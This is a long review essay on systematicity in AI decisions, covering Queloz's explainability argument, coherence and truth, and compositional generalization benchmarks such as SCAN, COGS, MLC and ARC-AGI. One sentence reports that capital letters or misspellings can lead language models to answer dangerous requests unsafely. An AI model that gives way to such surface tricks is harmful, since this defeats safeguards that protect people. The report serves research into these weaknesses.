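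The assistant's mind could be fragmented in this way, with one fragment applying when a file mentions a gap in work and another when it mentions ten years of contributions. But this defence depends on how hard it is to bring the fragments together. A clerk who handled hundreds of other claims between Ana's and Ben's has a fair excuse for not noticing the conflict, but a system that can read both files in seconds has a much weaker one, and it has none once somebody has shown it the two files side by side.

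*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether a model's beliefs belong to the base model, to a single running instance of it, or to a persona it has adopted, and finds that beliefs change enough during deliberation for the distinction to be useful in some cases. If each instance has its own beliefs, the instance that refused Ana and the instance that paid Ben may both have been rational. But the same office sent both letters and is responsible for giving Ana an answer.

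## Does the demand for systematicity include the demand for explanation?

A proper answer to Ana would explain why her gap counted when Ben's did not, and nobody could write that explanation without first making the two decisions consistent. Queloz thinks explanations generally require consistency in this way, and that people who ask a machine for explanations are therefore asking for one part of systematicity.

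His main argument starts from trust:

1. People who rely on an AI system have to decide whether to accept its outputs.
2. A key test of a claim is whether it fits into the wider system of things they already take to be true.
3. An explanation helps them apply this test by setting out what supports the claim.
4. Not every explanation helps. A good one agrees with the system's other explanations, supports them or draws support from them, and does not rest on a principle invented for the occasion.
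5. So the standards for a good explanation are those of systematicity.
6. So the demand for explainability is part of the demand for systematicity.

Queloz argues similarly from what people need in order to understand an output and to check that a decision is fair. These arguments concern outputs and the people who use them, and he does not claim that systematicity would give developers the mechanisms they look for.

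This argument appears to have no published reply. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger 2025) comments on Queloz's other 2025 paper, which is about truth and ethics, and his *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* stays with that subject. Goodale and Mascarenhas defend a different argument, Fodor and Pylyshyn's older challenge. The objections about coherence and truth, and about double standards, come from debates that began before Queloz's paper. The distinction between faithful and unfaithful explanations is also older, but its use here against his argument is new.

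The last step is the easiest to doubt. A good witness statement has to be consistent, but a judge who asks for one also wants to know what the witness saw.

### Order without a true account

Queloz is clearly right that explanations do not guarantee order. Suppose a school marks essays with a program whose code every pupil can read. Teachers have added 400 rules over the years. One takes off marks for more than five quotations and another for fewer than eight, so an essay with six loses marks under both. The program can list exactly which rules produced each mark, even though some of the rules conflict.

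The reverse can also happen. Suppose a city gives heating grants to households with an income below 20,000 euros. A network decides the applications, and a second program writes the letters by finding a rule that fits each decision. The network has learned to decide by postcode. Last year, all applicants below the limit lived in certain postcodes and all those above it lived elsewhere, so all 5,000 decisions were correct. Each letter stated the applicant's true income and cited the income rule. The decisions and letters never contradict one another, they cover every application, and a single principle supports them all. They do about as well as possible on Queloz's five dimensions, but no letter describes what produced the decision.

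This year, a block of expensive flats opens in one of the poorer postcodes, and the network awards grants to the people who move in. Someone who knew about the postcodes could have predicted this, unlike someone who had read only the letters.

The five dimensions do not include faithfulness, because they measure how claims relate to one another, while an explanation's faithfulness depends on how it relates to what happened inside the system.

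A letter that says "We refused your grant because your income is 24,000 euros" can be read as a justification or as a report of what caused the refusal. The justification is correct, since the rule does require a refusal, but the report is false. Müller's credit card applicant wanted a justification. But a woman who suspects that a bank turned her down because of her surname wants to know what caused the decision, and a good reason the bank could have had does not answer her question. Queloz cannot set her question aside as one about building better models, because she isn't a developer.

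His description of rational opacity covers both how an output "was derived" and why people should accept it, but his argument deals only with acceptance. He also writes that systematisation lets others verify that a decision is "indeed based on the right kind of supporting considerations". Order alone cannot establish that, because last year's heating letters would have passed a test for order.

### Whether consistency can replace faithfulness

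Queloz could answer that an unfaithful letter is inconsistent with the facts about the network, since he counts an explanation that conflicts with the facts as a failure of systematicity. But every false statement conflicts with some fact. If that were enough to fail on consistency, consistency would mean truth. Assessing the letters would then require investigating the network, which is what people who demand faithful explanations already wanted.

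A better reply would widen the set of outputs. If income decided the refusal, the same application with an income of 15,000 euros should succeed. An auditor can submit that application, but the network still decides by postcode and refuses again, which contradicts the rule in the first letter. An explanation implies something about what the system would do in other cases, so a set of outputs covering every possible case would expose many unfaithful letters as inconsistent.

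This recovers much of the faithfulness, but not all of it. Nobody can submit every case, and an auditor who doesn't suspect that postcodes matter may never vary them separately from income. Two mechanisms can also give the same results in every case tested and still work differently, which is why safety researchers also want evidence from inside a model. Explanation therefore still has a separate role. For most users its value is practical, because knowing the mechanism helps them choose which cases to try.

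### Coherent falsehoods

The second step of Queloz's argument faces an older problem, which is that a coherent story can be false. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified if it coheres with a person's other beliefs. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the immediate objection that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is unclear how it could be a guide to the world outside.

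In 1999, the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of how strongly two claims cohere:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

The numerator is the probability that both claims are true, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. Unrelated claims therefore score 1, claims that make each other more likely score above 1, and claims that cannot both be true score 0.

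Suppose a chatbot tells a user that an obscure painter trained in Vienna and that a professor at the Vienna academy taught her. Both claims are false. Beforehand, the user would have given the first a probability of 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, and the two together 4 per cent. The measure is

0.04 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 8,

so each claim, if true, would make the other eight times as likely. The chatbot also says, correctly, that the painter was left-handed and was born on a Tuesday. Those two claims score 1.

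Glass and Olsson each proposed a rival measure in 2002, which divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is. The false pair scores 0.04 / 0.11, or about 0.36. If one painter in ten is left-handed, the true pair scores about 0.06. Both measures describe coherence well enough, but neither was meant for judging whether the claims are true in a single case such as this one.

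Shogenji's measure also rises steeply with repetition. If n witnesses all make the same claim, and its probability is p, their statements score 1/pⁿ⁻¹. If the probability that the painter trained in Vienna is 1/10, ten answers that all say so would score a billion.

### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement between witnesses is usually evidence that what they say is true. Unreliable witnesses who have not influenced one another are unlikely to tell the same false story, because they could have told so many others. Suppose each witness is four times as likely to say that the painter trained in Vienna if it is true as if it is false. If the probability starts at 10 per cent, one witness raises it to about 31 per cent, two to 64 and three to 88.

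If the second and third witnesses only copied the first, the probability stays at 31 per cent. If each witness is equally likely to say "Vienna" whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 10 per cent, however many independent witnesses agree. Laurence BonJour had thought that agreement could make even such witnesses credible. Olsson proved in 2002 that it cannot, given the standard definitions of independence and of having no credibility. Some philosophers have since questioned those definitions.

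A chatbot's answers meet Lewis's conditions poorly. The chatbot produces each word from the text so far, so it may mention the professor only because it has already mentioned Vienna. Generating ten new answers doesn't remove the problem, because they all come from the same weights and can repeat the same mistake.

Adding an explanation can even make a story less probable. People who hear that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly may suspect a mistake. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the story more coherent, but three claims are never more likely to be true together than two of them alone. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield concluded from a similar case in 1994 that coherence does not lead to truth. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that they had ignored the evidence of the reports themselves. If a third person independently reports that Tweety is a penguin, the longer story can be more probable than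 the shorter one was before that report. This reply does not apply if one chatbot supplies both the puzzling claims and the explanation that reconciles them, because the explanation does not come from an independent source.

### What the impossibility theorems show

Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that greater coherence does not guarantee a greater probability of truth, however coherence is measured, even when witnesses are independent and fairly reliable and other things are equal. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

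Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims. Which set is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the witnesses are. The numbers below illustrate this for two sets in which all three claims are equally probable.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 70% |
| All three false | 70% | 20% |
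| Coherence by Shogenji's measure | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from good witnesses | 83% | 93% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from poor witnesses | 35% | 33% |

Good witnesses are ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false, while poor witnesses are only twice as likely. If good witnesses are wrong at all, they have probably made just one mistake, and Set 1 gives a single mistake a higher probability. With poor witnesses, the possibility of several mistakes matters more, and the order of the sets reverses.

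A measure of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, so it has to rank the two sets the same way however reliable the witnesses are. Whichever set it ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true for some level of reliability. Shogenji's measure ranks them wrongly for the good witnesses.

Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. He compares two ways of assigning probabilities that give the witnesses' agreement different degrees of coherence. He can always make the less coherent case more probable by choosing how likely the witnesses are to be reliable.

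These theorems rule out a guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is also the more probable, but for almost all the established measures of coherence, it is in most cases. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) discusses several ways for defenders of coherence to resist both results. One strategy is to hold more things fixed when comparing two sets, but Olsson warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this could make the link between coherence and probability true by definition.

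Coherence is not a general test of whether sources are reliable either. Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that witnesses are more likely to be reliable when their reports are more coherent. Shogenji, in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, describes a simple model in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends only on its initial probability and how strongly each piece of evidence individually bears on it, so coherence makes no separate contribution.

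Queloz's second step holds up fairly well against this. The step is to check whether an output fits what people already take to be true, which includes many things they have good reason to believe. But this check is least useful to people who know little about the subject. The user who asks about the painter has hardly any beliefs that the answer could contradict, so she can check only whether the chatbot's answers are consistent with each other. She would learn more from a contradiction than from agreement. If she reads in one answer that the painter never left Lisbon and in another that the painter trained in Vienna, she knows that at least one is false, however reliable the chatbot usually is.

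### Treating like cases alike

Queloz's best case is fairness, because Ana's letter alone could not show how the office had treated Ben. A defender of explanation could reply that a full explanation would include the comparison. For example, if a woman asks why the city refused her when it paid her neighbour, a complete answer has to mention the neighbour.

But if explanations have to include this much, demanding them already means demanding order, and one could just as well call systematicity a part of explainability. The choice of term matters little, because an auditor still has to check whether each stated reason produced its decision and whether the reasons agree across decisions. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other.

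Vague principles make unequal treatment hard to find. Suppose a university's software rejects applicants for "insufficient evidence of commitment". In practice, it requires two years of volunteering from state-school applicants and one year from everyone else. The rejection letters all cite the same principle and don't contradict each other. To find the difference, an auditor has to compare the volunteering records or get the university to say how much evidence is sufficient. This supports Queloz's view that people must spell out their principles before anyone can judge how orderly those principles are.

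Spelling them out does not settle which cases are alike. If the university openly expected more from state-school applicants, calling this unfair would require a view about which differences should matter, and none of the five dimensions provides one.

### Order that persuades

Queloz says that orderly messages persuade because people have come to treat order as a sign of truth and authority. This habit was probably reasonable when people wrote all the messages. Suppose 60 per cent of true answers and 20 per cent of false ones are well organised. If an answer has an even chance of being true before we consider its organisation, learning that it is well organised raises that chance to 75 per cent.

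If a machine organises 95 per cent of both its true and its false answers well, good organisation is no longer evidence that an answer is true. A reader who still treats it as evidence will be 75 per cent sure of an answer when she should be 50 per cent sure. She needs something that false answers usually lack, such as a source she can open and check. Making the answers messier would not help her.

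### A double standard for machines

People often fail to meet these demands themselves. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons often do not match how they decided.

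Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, demanding more transparency from these systems is a mistake.

Hill rejects the second premise. He thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person, and comparatively safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and have different goals, so they are more worrying than humans even when they are equally transparent. His extreme example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do.

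Hill's more ordinary example is prejudice. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, and suggest that compulsory software updates could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. Hill answers that human racism takes predictable forms, whereas AI may create new forms and new ways of hiding them.

People vary more than Hill suggests, which is why people in court care which judge they get. But this variation can also protect the public. A biased official affects only the people whose files reach her desk, and her colleagues may decide differently. If the office uses a biased model instead, everyone whose file is run through it is affected. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, where they argue that algorithms should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situations.

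The objection that AI is being held to a double standard has little force against Queloz's demand for systematicity. He bases that demand on what people already expect of judges and ethics committees, and he sets the degree of systematicity required by what people need it for, not by how much humans usually achieve.

Requiring a machine's explanations to be faithful asks more of it than we ask of a judge, because nobody can look inside a judge's head to check that the reasons in her judgment were the ones that moved her. But the machine is also much easier to test. A judge would remember a file she had already seen, but an auditor can give a model the same file a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and compare the results.

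## Do current models combine known parts reliably?

Researchers test compositional competence by showing a model some combinations of parts and asking it about others. For example, an office could train an assistant on files in which Ana employs Ben and Ben employs Cleo, then give it a file in which Cleo employs Ana. Only the combination is new, so a wrong answer could not be due to an unknown name, and the assistant could not have memorized the right one.

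The difficulty of such a test depends on what the researchers hold back. In this example, Cleo has never appeared as an employer, so the assistant has to place her name in an unfamiliar role. In 1994, the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley called this ability strong systematicity. If every name has already appeared in the same role in other files, weak systematicity is enough. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* applies Hadley's levels to the main benchmarks and finds that many of them require only the weaker forms.

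The method also assumes that researchers know what data a model was trained on. They did for networks that learned only from a given training set, but large language models are trained on so much text that it may already include the "new" combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026). Because of it, most of the controlled evidence comes from small networks that researchers train themselves, and results for the strongest models are harder to interpret.

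### SCAN and COGS

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN in 2018. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network must translate each one into a list of actions. For example, "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets at random, their networks translated more than 99 per cent of the test commands correctly. When the test commands required longer action lists than any in training, the best network got 20.8 per cent right. In another version, the training set included "jump" only by itself, but included other verbs in every kind of command. The best network then correctly translated 1.2 per cent of the new commands containing "jump".

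Later models' results depend heavily on how they approach the task. In *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2023), Zhou and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 break each command into shorter ones and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples, it got at least 99 per cent right on every version of SCAN, including the one that tests length. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), Fu and Liu instead trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to produce the whole action list directly. After learning to imitate correct answers, it got 11.9 per cent of the long commands right. Further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for the better ones, raised this to 23.4 per cent, hardly better than the small networks of 2018.

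Reinforcement learning also taught the model less than this increase suggests. When Fu and Liu allowed ten attempts at each command, the two versions of the model solved almost the same share, 23.8 and 24.4 per cent. The training mostly made the model more likely to give a right answer it could already produce.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, tests whether a model can produce the logical structure of English sentences. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the model must identify an act of eating, the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as what is eaten. Some words appear only as subjects in training and only as objects in the test. The networks Kim and Linzen tested got 96 to 99 per cent right on ordinary sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations. Fu and Liu's Llama model got 81.1 per cent right on the new combinations when trained by imitation and 83.9 per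 cent after reinforcement learning.

Some of the original difficulty came from the notation. In 2023, Wu and colleagues published ReCOGS, a revision that removed irrelevant symbols from the answers and changed how people and things were numbered. The meanings stayed the same, but the same networks did much better on new sentence structures. Other researchers had already shown that simple modelling tricks were enough for a good score on SCAN. A score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a network can combine known parts, because the network can fail over details of format or succeed by a shortcut.

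### Meta-learning for compositionality

In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a method for training networks to recombine parts, which they called meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. The network practises on a large number of tiny artificial languages instead of learning one:

1. A program makes up a language. Four nonsense words stand for colours, and three others stand for rules, such as repeating a colour three times.
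2. The program writes some example phrases with their translations into coloured discs, and adds a new phrase without a translation. It joins all of this into a single input.
3. The network predicts the missing discs, and training adjusts its weights toward the correct answer. The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models.
4. The next language gives the words different meanings. Remembering what a word meant last time is useless, so the network has to work out its meaning from the new examples.
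5. After 100,000 practice languages, the weights stay fixed. The network then has to interpret languages whose combinations of rules are supposed to be new to it.

Suppose "dax" means red, "fep" means blue and "kiki" means green. The examples show that "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" means three blue ones. The network then has to translate "kiki blicket", and it should answer with three green discs even though it has seen "kiki" only by itself.

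Lake and Baroni also gave such puzzles to people, who could do them without special practice. They reported that one version of their network was "perfectly systematic" and that the method had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

### What the critics found

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the supposedly perfect version, a small network trained only for this task. Their results are evidence about whether this training method produces the ability that Lake and Baroni claimed, but they don't directly show what frontier models can do.

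Goodale and Mascarenhas used a language from the original study with three rules, "thrice", "surround" and "after". They kept its example phrases and changed only the phrase to translate, generating 100 at random and testing each with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 of them right under every pairing, 24 under some and 25 under none. Which word is paired with which colour should make no difference.

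One phrase had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that the examples show only by itself. "Surround" puts red on both sides of blue, "thrice" makes three blues, and "after" moves the last part to the front, so the answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46 per cent of the 4,320 pairings. Another 24 per cent of its answers fit a different way of grouping the words, and the rest fit no grouping.

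The network did succeed on the same phrase with blue in all three places. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the all-blue phrase is six blue discs, so the network could not put the colors in the wrong order.

Accuracy on the phrase also depended on which colour was held back from the examples and on the order of the examples, though neither affects the rules. Accuracy was 62 per cent for green but only 16 per cent for yellow. Shuffling the examples improved the results for every colour, but yellow was still lowest at 41 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for red.

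The network also struggled with unfamiliar lengths. Every rule in its training had produced between two and eight discs. It could not learn a rule that repeated a colour nine times, or one that left a single disc as it was. It failed on these rules even when the examples included the phrase and its translation, so it only had to copy the answer. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included shorter and longer rules. They didn't test people on these variations, but they strongly suspect people would have no such trouble.

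Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 languages used to validate the network combined rules in a way that had already occurred in training, if the choice of words and colours is ignored. This is a reason to doubt the network's original scores. They also ran the network ten times on each test phrase. In the worst language it got 41 per cent right, partly because it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The word for "twice" appeared in only one of the examples for that language, but a careful reader could still have told the two words apart.

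MLC taught a small network to work out the meanings of new words from a handful of examples, which had been difficult with earlier training methods. But the network could do this reliably only in languages very close to those it was trained on. GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, according to their supplementary results.

### Answering directly and working in steps

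SCAN became easy for GPT-3 when it translated one short command at a time. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of working step by step under controlled conditions. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of letters, then tested them on sequences absent from the training data. "Direct" models learned only from the final results, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write down the result of each function.

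Direct models often appeared to do well, but many of the test sequences were equivalent to sequences in the training data. For example, sorting the letters of "orange" and then keeping only the vowels gives "aeo", and so does keeping the vowels and then sorting them. A model that has learned one sequence can therefore pass a test on the other without combining anything. When Pruthi and colleagues made sure that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, the accuracy of direct models fell from about 70 per cent to 4 per cent.

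In another experiment, each function replaced every letter according to a fixed random code, so combining functions almost always produced a code the model had never seen. Direct models got none of the new sequences right, even with only two functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect when the sequences were as long as those in training, but did worse on other lengths and when functions appeared in positions that were rare for them in training.

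Pruthi and colleagues found the same dependence on equivalent sequences in Gemma 3 1B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text. They also trained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short computer programs. It improved substantially on a program if its training included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly otherwise. They don't claim that this is the whole explanation, because real programs differ in too many ways at once.

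A model usually runs inside a harness, a program that decides what text the model receives and which tools it can use, and the harness can help it divide up a task. In one kind of harness, the Recursive Language Model, a long document stays outside the model's input, and the model writes code that sends pieces of it to fresh copies of the model. Each copy then gets a short, familiar task, even if the whole task is unlike anything in the training data. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model from the Qwen family in this harness on short tasks only. Its scores on versions 2 to 64 times longer rose along with its training scores, while the same model without a harness improved less.

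They also tested whether a model that can solve several tasks separately can solve them one after another. They selected 87 tasks that one of their trained models solved 97.5 per cent of the time. They then put four at a time into a chain, in which the model had to solve each task to receive the next. If its failures were unrelated, it should have completed about

0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90,

or 90 per cent of the chains. It completed 55.2 per cent.

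The estimate of 90 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that the model had already solved. But even if its success rate on single tasks were only 90 per cent, it should have completed about 66 per cent of the chains, and the test allowed two attempts at each task. Something about having the tasks in one long session made them harder. Advising the model to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered its success rate to 47.2 per cent, but training it to do this raised the rate to 77.5 per cent.

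This is a recent model of moderate size, and an office could easily miss the kind of failures it makes. Even if the office checked separately that its assistant could read a contract, count months of work and apply a rule, the office would not know how often the assistant could do all three in one claim.

### Parts that interfere with one another

In the SCAN benchmark, "jump twice" means the same thing whatever comes after it, and each command states which actions to perform and in what order. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that these features make such benchmarks too easy. In their test, TranSGrid, a model sees two boards of 36 digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move can shift a row or column, or rotate a block of four cells. Because the moves overlap, one can undo part of what another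 has done.

Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million boards. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6 per cent of ordinary new boards. On TranSGrid, which includes many combinations of moves that partly cancel out, it solved 55.3 per cent, and on the hardest third it solved 15.8 per cent. Most boards in that third needed more moves than any in training, but there was also a gap between TranSGrid and ordinary boards that needed fewer moves.

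When Qi and colleagues confined the moves to separate parts of the board, the largest model solved 78.4 per cent, about as many as on the ordinary test. This is good evidence that interference between moves caused the difficulty. When they instead gave the model every move except the last, it solved 65.3 per cent with its first answer, still well below its ordinary score, and 78.4 per cent if any of eight answers counted.

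Finding moves that lead to a given board also requires search, so a model could fully understand how two moves combine and still fail to find the right ones. TranSGrid measures a more useful ability than SCAN does, but when a model fails, it is harder to tell which part of that ability is missing.

Xu and colleagues removed the need for search and for unseen combinations. They showed a model all 16 examples of a simple mapping and asked for a program that reproduced them. Each example paired a string of four letters with a grid of 16 cells, and each letter controlled four of the cells. The best program states separately what each letter does, while the worst simply lists the 16 examples. The score is

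100 × (320 − L) / 280,

where L is the number of entries in the program's table of rules, plus 20 for every example that the program gets wrong. The separate rules need 40 entries and score 100. The full list needs 320 and scores 0, although it makes no mistakes.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when the first letter controlled the first row of the grid, the second letter the second row, and so on. No model scored more than 10 when each letter controlled four cells scattered at random. Shuffling which letter controlled which row also lowered most models' scores. The shuffled rule was just as simple, but it no longer followed the order in which the text presented the letters and rows. Four models that Xu and colleagues checked could write an almost perfect program when given the rules in words, so weak programming was not the cause.

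Most of these models date from early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But the experiment also shows that giving right answers and stating the right rule are different abilities. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, saw 8 of the 16 examples and filled in the grids for the rest. When the letters controlled columns, it got 53 per cent of those grids right, but the programs it wrote after seeing all 16 examples scored 0. An assistant that handles new files correctly may therefore be unable to describe how the parts of a file determine the outcome, even when given every file.

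### What ARC-AGI adds

ARC-AGI is the best-known test of new combinations on which developers report results for their strongest models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In ARC-AGI-2, many puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 solved 3 per cent of the puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8 per cent, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

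No small set of memorised rules would solve nearly all of these puzzles, so current models must be able to find and apply combinations of rules that are at least unusual. It would be wrong to conclude from SCAN, or from the failures of MLC, that neural networks cannot do this.

We cannot tell from the score which combinations were new to the model. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* makes a related argument that the original ARC puzzles may well require strong systematicity, but that nobody has systematically described how they were constructed, so researchers cannot check which concepts appear in which new contexts. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles. And because a score counts puzzles separately, it does not measure compositional competence, which is a connection between abilities. To test for that connection, researchers would have to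 take the puzzles a model solves, swap the colours or exchange the roles of two shapes, and check whether the model still solves them.

The results also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a later test that requires exploring small interactive environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. An office that chose an assistant by its published score would need to know which setup was used.

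### Whether behaviour is enough

Every result so far concerns models' behaviour, which a lookup table could reproduce without any recombinable parts. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations inside the model, and argues that researchers often test for the behaviour but claim to have found the representations.

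The survey compares this to a mistake in animal research. Experimenters showed an animal two identical shapes, then let it choose between another pair of identical shapes and a pair of different ones. Animals that chose the identical pair seemed to understand what "same" means. Later experiments showed that some of them were responding only to how much the items in a set varied, not to the concept of sameness.

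A failed test is also ambiguous, because a model may lack structured representations or may have them and not use them. Kobayashi and colleagues found a case of the second kind in 2024. They trained a transformer on problems that depended on a few hidden quantities, and they could read those quantities off its internal activity. Yet the model failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only after they added a component that received the quantities explicitly.

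Interpretability researchers have found some of the mechanisms that language models would need for composition. Feng and Steinhardt identified patterns of activity that large models use to track which thing goes with which, a possible answer to the old question of how a network stores who loves whom. But their sentences used verbs whose subject and object could not be swapped, so the experiment did not test whether a model that represents John loving Mary can also represent Mary loving John.

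Other studies have found components that do the same job in different contexts. For example, researchers can extract a pattern of activity from a model that is producing opposites, insert it while the model is processing other text, and make the model give the opposite of a word there too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of components that identifies who receives something. If a text mentions John and Mary and then has John hand over a drink, the model has to supply Mary's name. Some components detect that John's name appears twice and suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. This looks like a rule that works for any two names, but small changes to the grammar of the sentence can stop it from working.

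There is also evidence that some models do well without any orderly representation. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it learned to predict the next turn very well. But the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained roads that could not exist, and many of its routes became invalid when they forced it to take detours. An ordinary test of next turns would not have revealed these problems, so looking inside a model can help an office predict where the model will fail on untested files.

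Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, who worked on SCAN and MLC, are more optimistic about models' behaviour. They argue that researchers should hold networks and people to the same standard, and that people don't follow rules perfectly either. For example, both people and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. They still see a gap between networks and people in compositionality, but say it is "smaller than ever before". They cite models that can write a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare, a combination unlikely to have been in the training data. They acknowledge that some of this evidence is anecdotal, but the rise in ARC-AGI scores since then supports their view.

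Goodale and Mascarenhas would answer that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain why no mind has only half of these abilities, not to imitate people. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Griffiths and colleagues mainly conclude that behaviour once taken as proof of symbols in the human mind is no longer proof, because networks now show much of it too. They call for more research into the mechanisms and allow that networks may turn out to implement symbol systems.

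A model that matches the human error rate may still make different kinds of errors, so the rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to rely on the model. A supervisor knows that clerks make mistakes on long sentences and late in the afternoon, and can check for them. Griffiths and colleagues themselves report that capital letters or misspellings can lead language models to answer dangerous requests unsafely, and few supervisors would think to check whether a model decides a claim differently when it is written in capital letters.

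## Do a model's answers agree with and support one another?

A supervisor who checks decisions one at a time can find that nearly all of them are right and still miss the ones that conflict. Suppose an assistant answers 97 per cent of questions correctly, and its mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The probability that it gets five related questions right is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86,

so about one set of five in seven contains a mistake.

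Another assistant with the same average might always fail on the same 3 per cent of questions. If someone asks it a question five times, it is right all five times in 97 per cent of cases. Its mistakes are at least predictable, so the office can learn to look for them. The office can't tell from the average accuracy which kind of assistant it has.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by testing 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. All five scored 100 per cent when one correct answer in four attempts was enough, but they averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated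 attempts and all the variants in a family. The highest score on this strictest measure was 92.4 per cent, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. The 85.8 per cent average is close to 0.97⁵ only by coincidence, since the exam does not consist of sets of five unrelated questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam doesn't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. It does show that the best models sometimes fail on questions they can answer. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. An office that receives typed forms would probably see fewer of these failures than one that reads photographs of payslips.

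### Mistakes that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which stays the same however often the model tries a question, and variance, which changes between tries:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the assistant ought to grant a claim, and each answer scores 1 if it grants the claim and 0 if it refuses. If the assistant grants the claim in nine runs out of ten, its average score is 0.9. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total error of 0.10. If it grants the claim in only one run out of ten, the variance is still 0.09, but the squared bias rises to 0.81 and the total error to 0.90.

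Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. In the example, it is 90 per cent for the assistant that is usually right and 10 per cent for the one that is usually wrong, although their answers vary equally. A high share can mean that a model is erratic, or that the rest of its error is small.

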